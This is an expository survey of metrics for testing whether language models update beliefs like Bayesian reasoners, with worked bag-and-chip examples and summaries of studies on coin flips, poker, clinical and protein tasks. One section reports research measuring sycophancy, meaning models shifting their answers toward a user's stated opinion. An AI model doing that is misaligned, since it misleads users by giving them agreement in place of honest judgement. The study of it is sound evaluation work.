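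When an agent chooses its own experiments, a fair test of its updating compares its beliefs with those of a *passive oracle*, which updates on the evidence the agent collected.

In the BayesBench movie task, the models had only average ratings, while the oracle had the full distribution of ratings. This difference alone can produce a large gap between their posteriors. Suppose that one type of viewer always gives a film three stars, and another gives it one star half the time and five stars the other half. Both types average three stars. If a user gives the film five stars, the oracle assigns a probability of 1 to the second type. A model with only the averages has no evidence for either type and should stay at 0.50. The gap is then 0.50, even though the model has made no mistake. Samanta and colleagues' results therefore cannot show how much of the gap comes from the missing information.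 A second oracle, given only the averages and a stated assumption about the distribution, could separate the effect of the missing information from the model's own errors.

### Total variation and the error of the mean

Suppose the conditions are met and a hypothetical model plays the original bag game. The probability it assigns to A starts at 0.50, then becomes 0.60, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.66 after successive draws of red, red, blue and red.

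| Chip | Model | Reference | Total variation | KL, reference to model | Update slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.100 | 0.022 | 0.48 |
| red | 0.65 | 0.845 | 0.195 | 0.095 | 0.25 |
| blue | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.050 | 0.006 | 0 |
| red | 0.66 | 0.845 | 0.185 | 0.087 | 0.05 |

*Total variation distance* adds up the absolute differences between two distributions and halves the sum:

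$$TV(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |P_i - Q_i|$$

The total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. With two hypotheses, it is the difference in the probability of A, so the final value is 0.845 − 0.66 = 0.185. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, also define it as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Someone who relied on the invented model after the fourth chip would therefore be off by at most 0.185 on the probability of any event.

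Total variation is easy to interpret, but it understates errors near certainty. If the reference is 0.999 and the model gives 0.99, the distance is only 0.009, even though moving from 0.99 to 0.999 would take almost three more red chips. Total variation also ignores any order among the hypotheses. If the reference puts probability 1 on a five-star rating, the distance is at its maximum of 1 whether the model puts probability 1 on four stars or on one star.

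The *error of the mean* accounts for order by comparing the averages of the two distributions. It is 1 for the model that predicts four stars and 4 for the model that predicts one star. But distributions with different shapes can have the same average. If the reference splits its probability evenly between one star and five, a model that is certain of three stars has an error of 0 and a total variation of 1.

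### KL divergence in both directions

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, uses ratios of probabilities instead of differences. With $P$ for the reference and $Q$ for the model,

$$KL(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

is the divergence from reference to model, in units called *nats*. After the fourth chip it is 0.845 ln(0.845/0.66) + 0.155 ln(0.155/0.34) = 0.087. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives the divergence from model to reference, here 0.104.

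Averaged over many games, the divergence from reference to model equals the amount by which the model's average logarithmic score falls short of the oracle's. *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models* (2026) uses a task in which models infer one of four codes from three noisy reports. The exact posterior favours the right code in only 55.5% of cases, and its average logarithmic penalty is 0.970. Two versions of a language model with an added internal state had penalties of 0.980 and 1.011, so they fell short by about 0.010 and 0.041 nats. The version with the larger shortfall made decisions as accurate as Bayes' rule allows, but its high probabilities were up to 0.07 too high.

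KL divergence from reference to model is large when the model nearly rules out a hypothesis that is still plausible, and infinite if the model gives such a hypothesis zero probability. The divergence from model to reference is large when the model keeps probability on a hypothesis that the evidence has nearly ruled out. Filbry and colleagues use the divergence from reference to model because they consider discarding a plausible hypothesis too early the worse mistake for a scientist. If the model gives a hypothesis zero probability, updating by Bayes' rule will keep it at zero whatever later experiments show.

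Their examples include two answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave to the same hard *ProteinWorld* problem when it could not run code. One answer heavily favours the protein Somatoplexin. The other gives zero probability to both Luminase and Somatoplexin, which have a combined probability of 0.423 under the oracle. The bottom rows show the distances from the oracle, calculated from these probabilities.

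| | Oracle | Answer favouring Somatoplexin | Answer with two zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0 |
| Total variation | | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| KL, reference to model | | 1.07 | 4.89 |
| KL, model to reference | | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | | 0.54 | 0.51 |

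The answer with two zeros is better by every measure except KL from reference to model. Its KL of 4.89 is finite only because Filbry and colleagues raise any model probability below 0.000001 to that floor and then rescale. A floor of 0.001 would give 1.97, and a floor of one in a billion would give 7.81. The answer with two zeros remains the worse of the two by this measure, but how much worse depends on the arbitrary choice of floor. A few such answers can also dominate an average over many runs.

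### Jensen–Shannon distance

The last row of the table avoids infinite values by comparing both distributions with their average, $M = (P+Q)/2$:

$$JS(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}KL(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}KL(Q\,\|\,M)}$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same formula without the square root. With base-2 logarithms, both the distance and the divergence range from 0 to 1. The invented model ends at a distance of 0.184, or 0.153 with natural logarithms, so a reported value is hard to interpret without the base. The distance is the same whichever distribution comes first. It stays finite when a probability is zero, so the probabilities need no floor, but it also doesn't single out a hypothesis that the model has ruled out and the ideal posterior has not.

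Ozelim and Zenil base their score on the divergence, with 0 for the worst possible predictor and 1 for the reference. A guesser that treats all symbols as equally likely scored about 0.85 on this scale, so they stretched the scale to give that guesser 0.5. In 63% of the scored steps of the task with inputs and outputs, the examples left only one possible answer, and every predictor had a divergence of zero. Averages that include these steps make models look closer to the reference than they are on the steps where there is still something to infer.

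### The update slope

None of these distances shows whether the model moved too little or too far. The *update slope* does. It divides the change in the model's log odds by the change that the evidence warrants:

$$\text{update slope} = \frac{\text{change in the model's log odds}}{\ln(\text{likelihood ratio})}$$

A slope of 1 is ideal, a lower slope means under-updating, and a higher slope means over-updating. The first red chip moves the invented model's log odds from 0 to 0.405 instead of the ideal 0.847, a slope of 0.48. The next three slopes are 0.25, 0 and 0.05, so the model has almost stopped responding to the evidence.

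The distances in the earlier table do not show this. When the blue chip arrives, total variation falls from 0.195 to 0.05, but only because the reference moves back towards the model's estimate, which stays the same. Even comparing log odds at the start and the end is misleading. The model ends at 0.663, which is 39% of the correct 1.695, but its average slope is only 0.20. Its lack of response to the blue chip offset much of its weak response to the red ones.

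A slope says nothing about the prior. The observer from the first section who starts 90% sure of A has a slope of exactly 1 for every chip, although its total variation is 0.40 before the first chip and still 0.135 after the fourth. To measure the use of old beliefs as well as new evidence, economists use a model that Grether proposed in 1980. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) applies it to people. In log odds it reads

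$$\text{posterior log odds} = \alpha \times \ln(\text{likelihood ratio}) + \beta \times \text{prior log odds}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the update slope, and $\beta$ is the weight on the earlier belief. A $\beta$ below 1 means that the updater underweights its prior, so the influence of earlier evidence fades over several turns.

Researchers usually estimate a slope by fitting a line through many updates. The line can have the wrong slope even when the points lie close to it. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger models' updates correlated more strongly with the expected ones, but that every model under-updated. A slope calculated from a single piece of weak evidence is unreliable. If 51% of the chips in bag A and 49% of those in bag B are red, drawing one red chip should raise the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.51. A model that states whole percentages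 gets a slope of 0 if it answers 50%, 1 if it answers 51% and 2 if it answers 52%.

### Accumulated error and the error of one update

In the bag game, the oracle starts from the shared prior and uses every chip drawn so far, so the distance between its posterior and the model's belief accumulates all the model's errors up to that point. To measure the error of a single update, one can instead start the oracle from the model's previous belief and give it only the latest chip.

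| Chip | Model | Oracle from the shared prior | Accumulated error | Oracle from the model's last belief | Error of this update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.100 | 0.70 | 0.100 |
| red | 0.65 | 0.845 | 0.195 | 0.778 | 0.128 |
| blue | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.050 | 0.443 | 0.207 |
| red | 0.66 | 0.845 | 0.185 | 0.813 | 0.153 |

Both errors are total variation distances. After the blue chip, the accumulated error is at its lowest and the update error is at its highest. The model's belief was at 0.65 before the blue chip and should have fallen below 0.50 after it.

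Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, define a single-step error of this kind using the truth probability. They compare the negative logarithm of the truth probability after the model's update and after a Bayesian update from the same starting belief. The difference has to be averaged over possible observations, because a wrong update can give a higher truth probability after a single observation. If the bag is A, for example, staying at 0.65 after a blue chip gives a higher truth probability than the correct 0.443. But seven in ten chips from bag A are red, and averaged over both colours, staying at 0.65 gives an error of 0.041 nats. Zou and colleagues assume that the single-step error grows roughly in proportion to the distance between the model's belief and the truth. They found a pattern consistent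 with this in Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

The restarted oracle, however, can hide a model's failure to update. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 1 after the first red chip and never changes it. Bayes' rule cannot move a probability of 1 either, so the restarted oracle also stays at 1, and the measured error is zero for every later update. The error would be large throughout if measured against the oracle that runs from the shared prior. Restarting also treats the model's last stated probability as its full belief, so any error in the readout carries into the oracle's starting point.

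### Heads-biased priors in coin flips

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tried to separate bad priors from bad updating in small open-weight models from 2023 and 2024. They asked for a coin flip in 50 wordings and read the token probabilities of "heads" and "tails". Before seeing any flips, every model favoured heads. Base models mostly gave heads a probability of 60% to 80% whatever bias the prompt stated, while models trained to follow instructions did somewhat better. Showing the models actual flips worked better than stating the bias. As few as three flips brought the predictions clearly closer to the true bias, though even 100 did not close the gap completely. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the models broadly followed Bayes' rule and that most of their error came from their priors.

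With only two outcomes, total variation distance equals the absolute error in the probability of heads. If a model starts with a bad prior but updates correctly, this distance should shrink as it sees more flips. Suppose a model starts as if it had seen seven heads and three tails, and then sees 20 heads in 100 flips. It should then give heads a probability of 27/110, or 0.245, while the reference with a uniform prior gives 0.206. The distance falls from 0.20 before the flips to 0.04 after them. However, a model that forgets old flips will also lose its initial preference for heads, so a shrinking distance does not establish that the updates are correct.

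Another experiment by Gupta and colleagues is more informative about the updates. The coin's chance of heads was 0.75 for the first 50 flips and 0.25 for the next 50. They modelled each language model as an observer that keeps a count of heads and a count of tails and multiplies both by $\gamma$ before adding each new flip. With $\gamma = 1$, this is ordinary updating for a coin that never changes. The best-fitting values ranged from 0.31 to 0.91. Llama 3.1 8B was fitted by 0.88, which means a flip keeps 28% of its weight after ten more flips. The value for the version trained to follow instructions was 0.47, which leaves less than 0.1%.

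Some forgetting is correct if the coin might change, just as the oracle gave less weight to old chips when the experimenter might swap the bags. But a coin that changes once in 100 flips does not justify a $\gamma$ of 0.31, which gives all the flips seen so far a combined weight of less than one and a half new flips. The study shows that bad priors explain much of the early error, but its fits also suggest faulty updating in several of the models.

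### Poorly aimed updates in poker

A poker player has to infer an opponent's hand from the visible cards and the opponent's bets. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 beliefs about the opponent's hand from Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, in two-player games. They built one oracle that uses only the cards and another that also updates on the opponent's actions.

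The model's beliefs were closer to those of the oracle that ignores the betting, but only by 0.014 in Jensen–Shannon distance (95% interval 0.011 to 0.017). The model's updates were three to six times as large as they should have been, and their correlation with the correct updates was only about 0.06, so the smaller distance to that oracle does not by itself show that the model mostly ignores the opponent's actions. Ilanyan and Jain describe the updates as nearly fixed in size, hardly depending on the strength of the evidence.

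The model moved its beliefs far too much, mostly in ways the evidence didn't justify, but the update slope alone would have suggested strong under-updating. The slope of a fitted line equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. If the model's updates vary three to six times as much as the correct ones, a correlation of 0.06 gives a slope between 0.18 and 0.36.

The model also underestimated the overall frequency of weak hands. It gave "trash" hands a probability of 17%, while the oracle gave them 66%. Some gap is expected because the oracle knew the opponent's style and the model did not, but this is unlikely to explain such a large error, since most possible hands are weak to begin with.

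## Tests that use only the model's own probabilities

Calculating an ideal Bayesian observer's posterior requires knowing the process that produced the evidence, which nobody knows for most questions outside the laboratory. Researchers can still ask a model for its prior, likelihoods and posterior, and check whether they are consistent with Bayes' rule. They can also check whether the model's changes in belief were unpredictable beforehand, as a Bayesian reasoner's would be.

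### The posterior that a model's own numbers imply

Suppose a model is judging whether a price negotiation will end in a deal. It starts at 0.5 and then learns that the buyer has asked about delivery dates. It thinks that buyers ask this in 80% of negotiations that end in a deal and in 40% of the others. Its *implied posterior*, the probability that Bayes' rule gives for its own prior and likelihoods, is

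$$P^*(\text{deal} \mid \text{question}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5} = 0.667.$$

If the model answers 0.75 when asked directly for the posterior, its four probabilities are inconsistent with each other. The mismatch doesn't show which of them is wrong.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) makes this comparison for people and two language models judging men and women. People's stated posteriors were lower than their own probabilities implied for men, by a median of 1.75 points, and higher for women, by a median of 1.58 points. Both models' stated posteriors were mostly lower than their own probabilities implied, but their errors clustered near zero, while people's varied widely. Nearly all of Claude's answers about men were just below 100%, so they had little room to be too high.

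Imran and colleagues, in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, use token probabilities instead of stated percentages. Each test has two rival classes, $c_1$ and $c_2$, and a piece of evidence $x$. The classes might be "surgeon" and "teacher", for example, and the evidence a remark about night shifts. Separate copies of the model supply the probability of each class before the evidence, the probability of each class after it, and the probability of the evidence given each class. The expected and observed updates are

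$$\Delta_{\text{expected}} = \ln \frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{observed}} = \ln \frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \ln \frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}.$$

The *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient*, or BCC, is the correlation between the two over many tests:

$$BCC = \text{Corr}(\Delta_{\text{expected}}, \Delta_{\text{observed}})$$

Imran and colleagues ran 6,460 tests on base models from five families. The BCC was 0.48 for a 140-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and 0.74 for a 15-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. Across all the models, its correlation with the logarithm of the number of parameters was 0.906. They did not test any models larger than the Qwen model or any trained to follow instructions.

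A model that always updates half as much as it should still gets a perfect BCC of 1. The update slopes that the paper lists range from about 0.3 to 0.48. Even in the Qwen model, about a quarter of the updates went in the wrong direction.

These slopes may exaggerate the under-updating. The probability of an exact sentence depends on its wording as well as its meaning, which adds noise to the expected updates and flattens the fitted line. If half the variance in the expected updates were noise, a model that updated perfectly would have a slope of 0.5 and a BCC of 0.71, close to the Qwen model's 0.48 and 0.74. Imran and colleagues don't know why every model under-updated, but they found lower slopes where the evidence was a less likely string of text, which would fit this explanation without establishing it.

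### The information processing gap

The economist Arnold Zellner suggested in 1988 that an updater should be judged by whether the information it puts out matches the information it takes in. Montcho, Rue and Filippone (2026), in *Coherent Information Deletion*, set out the accounting. Let $\pi(h)$ be the prior for hypothesis $h$, $\ell(h)$ the likelihood of the evidence under $h$, and $q(h)$ the posterior that the updater produces. The overall probability of the evidence is $m = \sum_h \pi(h)\,\ell(h)$. The inputs are the prior and the likelihood, and the outputs are $q$ and $m$. Zellner takes the logarithm of each, averages over $q$, and subtracts the inputs from the outputs:

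$$\text{gap} = \sum_h q(h)\big[\ln q(h) + \ln m\big] - \sum_h q(h)\big[\ln \pi(h) + \ln \ell(h)\big]$$

Collecting the logarithms gives

$$\text{gap} = \sum_h q(h) \ln \frac{q(h)}{\pi(h)\,\ell(h)/m}.$$

By Bayes' rule, the denominator $\pi(h)\,\ell(h)/m$ equals the implied posterior $P^*(h)$. The gap is therefore $KL(q \,\|\, P^*)$, the KL divergence from the model's posterior to the implied one. It can't be negative, and it is zero only when the two posteriors are the same.

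In the negotiation example, $m$ is 0.6. With a stated posterior of 0.75, the outputs total −1.073 nats and the inputs −1.090, a difference of 0.016. Computing the KL divergence between 0.75 and 0.667 directly gives the same number.

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, use this *information processing gap* to study how language models update. The gap measures only whether the posterior fits the prior and likelihoods. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026), in *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules*, point out that a posterior more concentrated around the truth than the one Bayes' rule gives still counts as a loss of information. Conversely, a model that gives a red chip the same probability from either bag, and so stays at 0.50 whatever chips are drawn, has a gap of zero.

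The gap also contains readout error. Researchers often collect the prior, likelihoods and posterior in separate requests. Filbry and colleagues found that answers from separate conversations often break the rules of probability, so a model that updated perfectly within each conversation could still show a gap.

### When the evidence is a user's opinion

Language models tend to agree with their users, which is called sycophancy. But a model that changes its answer after a user gives an opinion isn't always being sycophantic, because the opinion may be good evidence. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, try to separate sycophancy from reasonable updating with three versions of each question. The first contains no opinion, the second says that a named person believes in a particular outcome, and the third replaces the name with "I". The questions ask how conversations will end,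 whether actions are moral, and whether behaviour is acceptable in a given country.

The table shows how much further the average belief moved when the opinion was the user's rather than a third person's. The last column applies that shift to a belief of 0.50.

| Model | Extra change in log odds | A belief of 0.50 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.069 | 0.517 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.075 | 0.519 |
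| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.624 | 0.651 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.163 | 0.762 |

GPT-4o mini shifted by 0.323 when a third person held the opinion, so most of its total shift did not depend on the opinion being the user's. Treating the extra shift as sycophancy assumes that the user is no better informed than a stranger. That assumption is reasonable for these questions, but it would not be if the user were a patient describing their own pain.

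Atwell and colleagues also measure how far each answer is from the model's implied posterior. Even with no opinion in the prompt, the typical error (root mean square) ranged from 0.197 for GPT-4o mini to 0.454 for Mistral 7B. Adding the user's opinion increased the error in some models and reduced it in others. When the opinion pushed the model's belief up, the error rose if the belief had already been above the implied posterior, and mostly fell if it had been below. Atwell and colleagues describe the improvements as being right for the wrong reason.

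The rise in error was inevitable, since increasing a number that is already too high always takes it further from the target. Only the fall in error is informative, because the increase could have overshot the target. The implied posterior also leaves out the user's opinion as evidence. A model that treated the user as a modestly reliable witness would move away from that posterior and appear to make an error, even if the move was justified.

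### Changes of mind that nobody should be able to predict

A different kind of test needs no likelihoods from the model. After one red chip from the bags, the probability of A is 0.70. The next chip will be red with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, which would raise the belief to 0.845, and blue with probability 0.42, which would lower it to 0.50. The average of the two is

$$0.58 \times 0.845 + 0.42 \times 0.50 = 0.70.$$

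The observer expects to change its mind but can't tell in which direction, on average. If it expected to end up higher, it should already have moved. In general, with $b_t$ for the belief after $t$ pieces of evidence,

$$E[\,b_{t+1} \mid \text{evidence so far}\,] = b_t .$$

A sequence with this property is a *martingale*. Francetich and Kreps's result that belief in the truth rises on average is consistent with this property, because they average over draws from the bag actually in use, whereas the observer has to average over both bags. Yamin and colleagues apply a related test to their models' medical beliefs, and note that a decision-maker could sincerely hold beliefs that fail it.

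Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this with data that the models generated. Suppose a model sees 50 flips of a coin and predicts the next one, then invents 25 more flips and predicts again. The invented flips add no information about the coin, so the second prediction, averaged over many invented sequences, should match the first. Falck and colleagues call a mismatch "introspective hallucination", because the model's predictions have changed in response to nothing but its own output.

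Falck and colleagues tested models that are now old, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With 25 invented coin flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, though GPT-4 often did not. With 100 invented flips, more models fell outside that range. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on numbers drawn from a bell curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on invented patients with a symptom and a disease. The researchers concluded that the models did not learn from examples in a Bayesian way.

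The failures on long sequences are weaker evidence than the other failures. If a model has a 1% chance of going off track at each flip, it will go off track in 22% of 25-flip sequences and 63% of 100-flip sequences. Falck and colleagues also point out that errors accumulate in this way. A long sequence therefore tests both the model's beliefs about the coin and its ability to keep imitating one.

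### Bayesian on average

Bayes' rule gives the same answer for red, blue, red as for red, red, blue, but a language model may not. Chlon and colleagues accept that this rules out exact Bayesian updating and ask how much it costs. They first argued, in *LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization* (2025), that models are close to optimal when one averages over the possible orders of the evidence. A rewritten version, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, divides the error into two parts. If $b$ is the Bayesian prediction, $q_g$ the model's prediction for order $g$, and $\bar q$ the average of the model's predictions over all orders, then

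$$\text{average of } KL(b \,\|\, q_g) = KL(b \,\|\, \bar q) + J,$$

where $J$ is the extra cost of seeing the evidence in a single order. It is never negative. Suppose the right answer is 0.70, and the model gives 0.80 for one order and 0.60 for the other. Its average is exactly right, so the first term is zero, but $J$ is 0.025 nats. A user who presents the evidence once pays that cost and gets no benefit from the accurate average.

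The gap between a model's predictions and the Bayesian ones can be small. Chlon and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 on coin flips, mixing 1% of a uniform guess into its predictions to avoid probabilities near zero. After 256 flips, the predictions were on average 0.020 bits from the Bayesian ones for the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter version. With that many flips, reporting the share of heads does almost as well as Bayes' rule, so the comparison is more informative after only a few flips. There too, the models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones than to the share of heads.

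Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions instead of coins. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question repeatedly in one list, and recorded the probability it gave each option at every step. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with five answers the model had given in separate requests removed most of the drift.

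A settled belief was not necessarily more accurate. On a set of commonsense questions, the model was right 78% of the time when it answered directly, but only 50% of the time when Kim and colleagues used the long list without starting answers. With five starting answers, accuracy returned to 78%. They stress that the martingale property is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian updating. A model that picked its first answer at random and then always repeated it would satisfy the property, since the average probability of each option would never change.

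### Clinging to the prior or over-reacting

With real evidence, the direction of a predictable change in belief can be informative. *Martingale Score* (2025) fits a line to many updates, plotting the change in belief against the earlier belief. A Bayesian's slope should be zero. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to go higher and low ones lower, which the paper calls *entrenchment*. A negative slope means beliefs tend to swing back, as they do after an over-reaction.

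Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, added a second measure, which economists had developed for people. *Belief movement* is the sum of the squared changes in all the probabilities. Uncertainty is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, so it is zero for a belief that is certain. If $\pi_t$ is the list of probabilities at step $t$, the martingale property gives

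$$E\|\pi_t - \pi_{t-1}\|^2 = E\|\pi_t\|^2 - \|\pi_{t-1}\|^2,$$

since the average of $\pi_t$ is $\pi_{t-1}$. The right-hand side is the expected fall in uncertainty. A Bayesian's beliefs should therefore move, on average, exactly as much as its uncertainty falls.

The bag example shows how this distinguishes different updaters. Each updater in the table has seen one red chip and is about to see another chip, which is red with probability 0.58.

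| Change in log odds per chip | Belief after one red chip | Belief after a second red chip | Belief after a blue chip | Expected movement | Expected fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the correct amount | 0.604 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| Correct | 0.70 | 0.845 | 0.50 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| Twice the correct amount | 0.845 | 0.967 | 0.50 | 0.117 | 0.016 |

The over-reacting updater moves a great deal and learns little, because it keeps having to take back what it concluded too soon.

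Akke and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose batches of experiments to find the best protein, catalyst or reaction conditions. For six of the seven datasets, another model read their reasoning and estimated how likely each option, such as a given temperature, was to belong to the best combination. The researchers also inferred beliefs from the experiments the models chose, and these agreed fairly well with the estimates from the reasoning (correlation 0.76).

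Random error in such readings makes any agent seem to over-react. If a true belief of 0.70 is read as 0.75, the next reading will probably be lower, so the belief appears to swing back. Akke and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each change with the reading from one step earlier, whose error is separate. For a simulated Bayesian with noisy readings, the slope was −0.035 before the correction and 0.002 after it, where the true value is zero.

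After the correction, the language models still over-reacted on average at every step, whether they saw full chemical names, only chemical properties, or unrelated words, such as the names of cars and trees, in place of all the chemistry. The first batch of results moved their beliefs about three times as much as later batches did. *Martingale Score* had instead found entrenchment when models reasoned about forecasts and academic papers. Reading errors can't explain that difference, because they push the slope the other way.

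A bad prior could explain part of the over-reaction, however. For example, the observer who is 90% sure of bag A although the coin is fair appears to over-react even when it updates correctly. After one chip, its belief is equally likely to be 0.955 or 0.794, so it falls to 0.874 on average. Its belief moves while its average uncertainty rises, so both measures point to over-reaction. The martingale property holds when the data follow the observer's own predictions, which Falck and colleagues ensured by having the models generate the data. In real experiments, the prior has to be right as well. The models also over-reacted when the prompt contained no chemistry, which suggests that mistaken chemical beliefs do not explain all of the over-reaction, but a model could also have unjustified expectations about cars and trees.

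### When exact updating gives worse answers

A gap between a model's answer and its implied posterior is not necessarily an error. Chen and colleagues compared several ways for language models to combine evidence with their beliefs. Some were nearly Bayesian, while others seemed to follow learned rules of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on the task than exact Bayesian updating. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' assumptions about the world are misspecified, so exact updating carries the mistakes in those assumptions into the answer.

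Suppose two updaters believe that the bags are split 90:10, when they are actually split 70:30. One applies Bayes' rule exactly. The other is cautious and changes its log odds by only half as much as its assumptions imply. The table compares each updater's belief after drawing red, red, blue, red with the posterior implied by its own assumptions and with the reference posterior for the real bags. The last column gives the log of the probability each updater assigns to the correct bag, averaged over all possible sets of four chips. Higher is better.

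| Updater | Probability of A | KL to implied posterior | KL to reference posterior | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, assumes 90:10 | 0.988 | 0 | 0.123 | −0.59 |
| Cautious, assumes 90:10 | 0.90 | 0.127 | 0.013 | −0.44 |
| Oracle, knows 70:30 | 0.845 | 0 | 0 | −0.43 |

The cautious updater comes close to the oracle despite its large information processing gap, while the exact updater does much worse despite being perfectly coherent. Caution helps here only because the assumed likelihoods are too strong. If both updaters used a 55:45 split for the bags, halving the changes would make the answers worse.

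*Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* argues that Bayesian inference is the best strategy for text like the training data, but generally not for unfamiliar prompts, where the model's assumptions no longer fit. The paper also argues that training does little to determine how a model responds to such prompts, so the model may not respond as a Bayesian would.

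Chen and colleagues' result might also arise because the likelihoods a model gives when asked differ from the ones that shape its answers. Its answers could then be close to Bayesian under assumptions it never stated, and the implied posterior would be worse only because it is calculated from bad numbers. Under either explanation, a gap between the model's answer and the implied posterior shows that the model's probabilities are inconsistent with each other, but not that the implied posterior is more accurate. Testing that requires scoring both against actual outcomes.

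The objection does not apply to an external reference whose assumptions are true. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) tells models exactly how a set of reports came about, including which reports share a source, and computes the correct probability $b$ that a statement is true. If $Y$ is 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false, and the model answers $q$, its expected squared error is

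$$E[(q - Y)^2] = b(1-b) + (q-b)^2 .$$

The first term is the error that remains even for a perfect updater, and the second is the squared distance from the reference. In the bag game, a model that answers 0.66 when the reference is 0.845 has an expected squared error of 0.165, with 0.131 from the first term and 0.034 from the second. Any departure from $b$ adds to the expected error, so no rule of thumb can be more accurate than the reference on average here.

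## Measuring how much evidence a model absorbs

A model's distance from the reference posterior measures its error, but not how much of the available evidence it used. A model that ends the bag game with a probability of 0.66 on the right bag has done well if the chips justified 0.67, but poorly if they justified 0.845. Zou and colleagues study *self-locking*, a training failure in which an agent stops asking useful questions and stops using the answers. They separately measure how much information the agent's questions bring in and how much of it the agent incorporates into its beliefs.

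### Supplied and absorbed information

Both accounts track the truth probability. Let $s^*$ be the true hypothesis, $b_t(s^*)$ the probability that the model gives it after $t$ turns, $\bar b_t(s^*)$ the probability that the oracle gives it, and $H$ the number of turns. The model's *policy* is its rule for choosing a question given a belief. The *information supplied* is the average rise in the oracle's truth probability when this policy chooses the questions:

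$$I = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \big(\bar b_{t+1}(s^*) - \bar b_t(s^*)\big)\right] = E\big[\bar b_H(s^*) - \bar b_0(s^*)\big]$$

The intermediate values cancel, so only the oracle's first and last beliefs matter.

For the model's own belief, Zou and colleagues separate the rises from the falls. *Absorbed belief progress*, $C$, is the average sum of the rises. *Harmful drift*, $D$, which they call "self-destructive belief drift", covers the falls:

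$$C = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \max\big(b_{t+1}(s^*) - b_t(s^*),\, 0\big)\right], \qquad D = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \max\big(b_t(s^*) - b_{t+1}(s^*),\, 0\big)\right]$$

The model's average net change is $C - D$.

The theory assumes that each question has exactly one possible answer under each hypothesis. Suppose four animals are equally likely and two of them can fly. If the answer is that the hidden animal can fly, the oracle removes the other two and rescales the remaining probabilities, so its truth probability rises from 0.25 to 0.50. Answers in such a task never count against the truth, so the oracle's truth probability never falls. A fall in the model's truth probability therefore indicates a mistake, at that turn or earlier.

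### The accounts for the bag game

Chips are noisier evidence because 30% of the chips in bag A are blue. The table applies the formulas to one game in which the bag is A. The invented model is the same one as in the earlier tables. The last two updaters are deliberately bad. One uses only the latest chip, and the other alternates between 0.6 and 0.5 regardless of the chips. All four start at 0.50.

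| Updater | Red | Red | Blue | Red | Sum of rises | Sum of falls | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.70 | 0.845 | 0.70 | 0.845 | 0.49 | 0.145 | 0.345 |
| Invented model | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Latest chip only | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Ignores the chips | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

The updater that ignores the chips scores higher on the sum of rises than the invented model, and the one that looks only at the latest chip scores more than twice as high as the oracle. Any belief that swings back and forth will score well, because each fall allows another rise. The sum can grow without limit as the game gets longer, but the information supplied can't exceed 1 minus the prior.

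Over all the four-chip games that bag A can produce, the probability the oracle assigns to the truth rises by a total of 0.43 on average and falls by 0.21, for a net gain of 0.22. If rises were counted as absorbed information and falls as harmful drift, even this perfect reasoner would appear to absorb almost twice the information supplied and to show a good deal of harmful drift.

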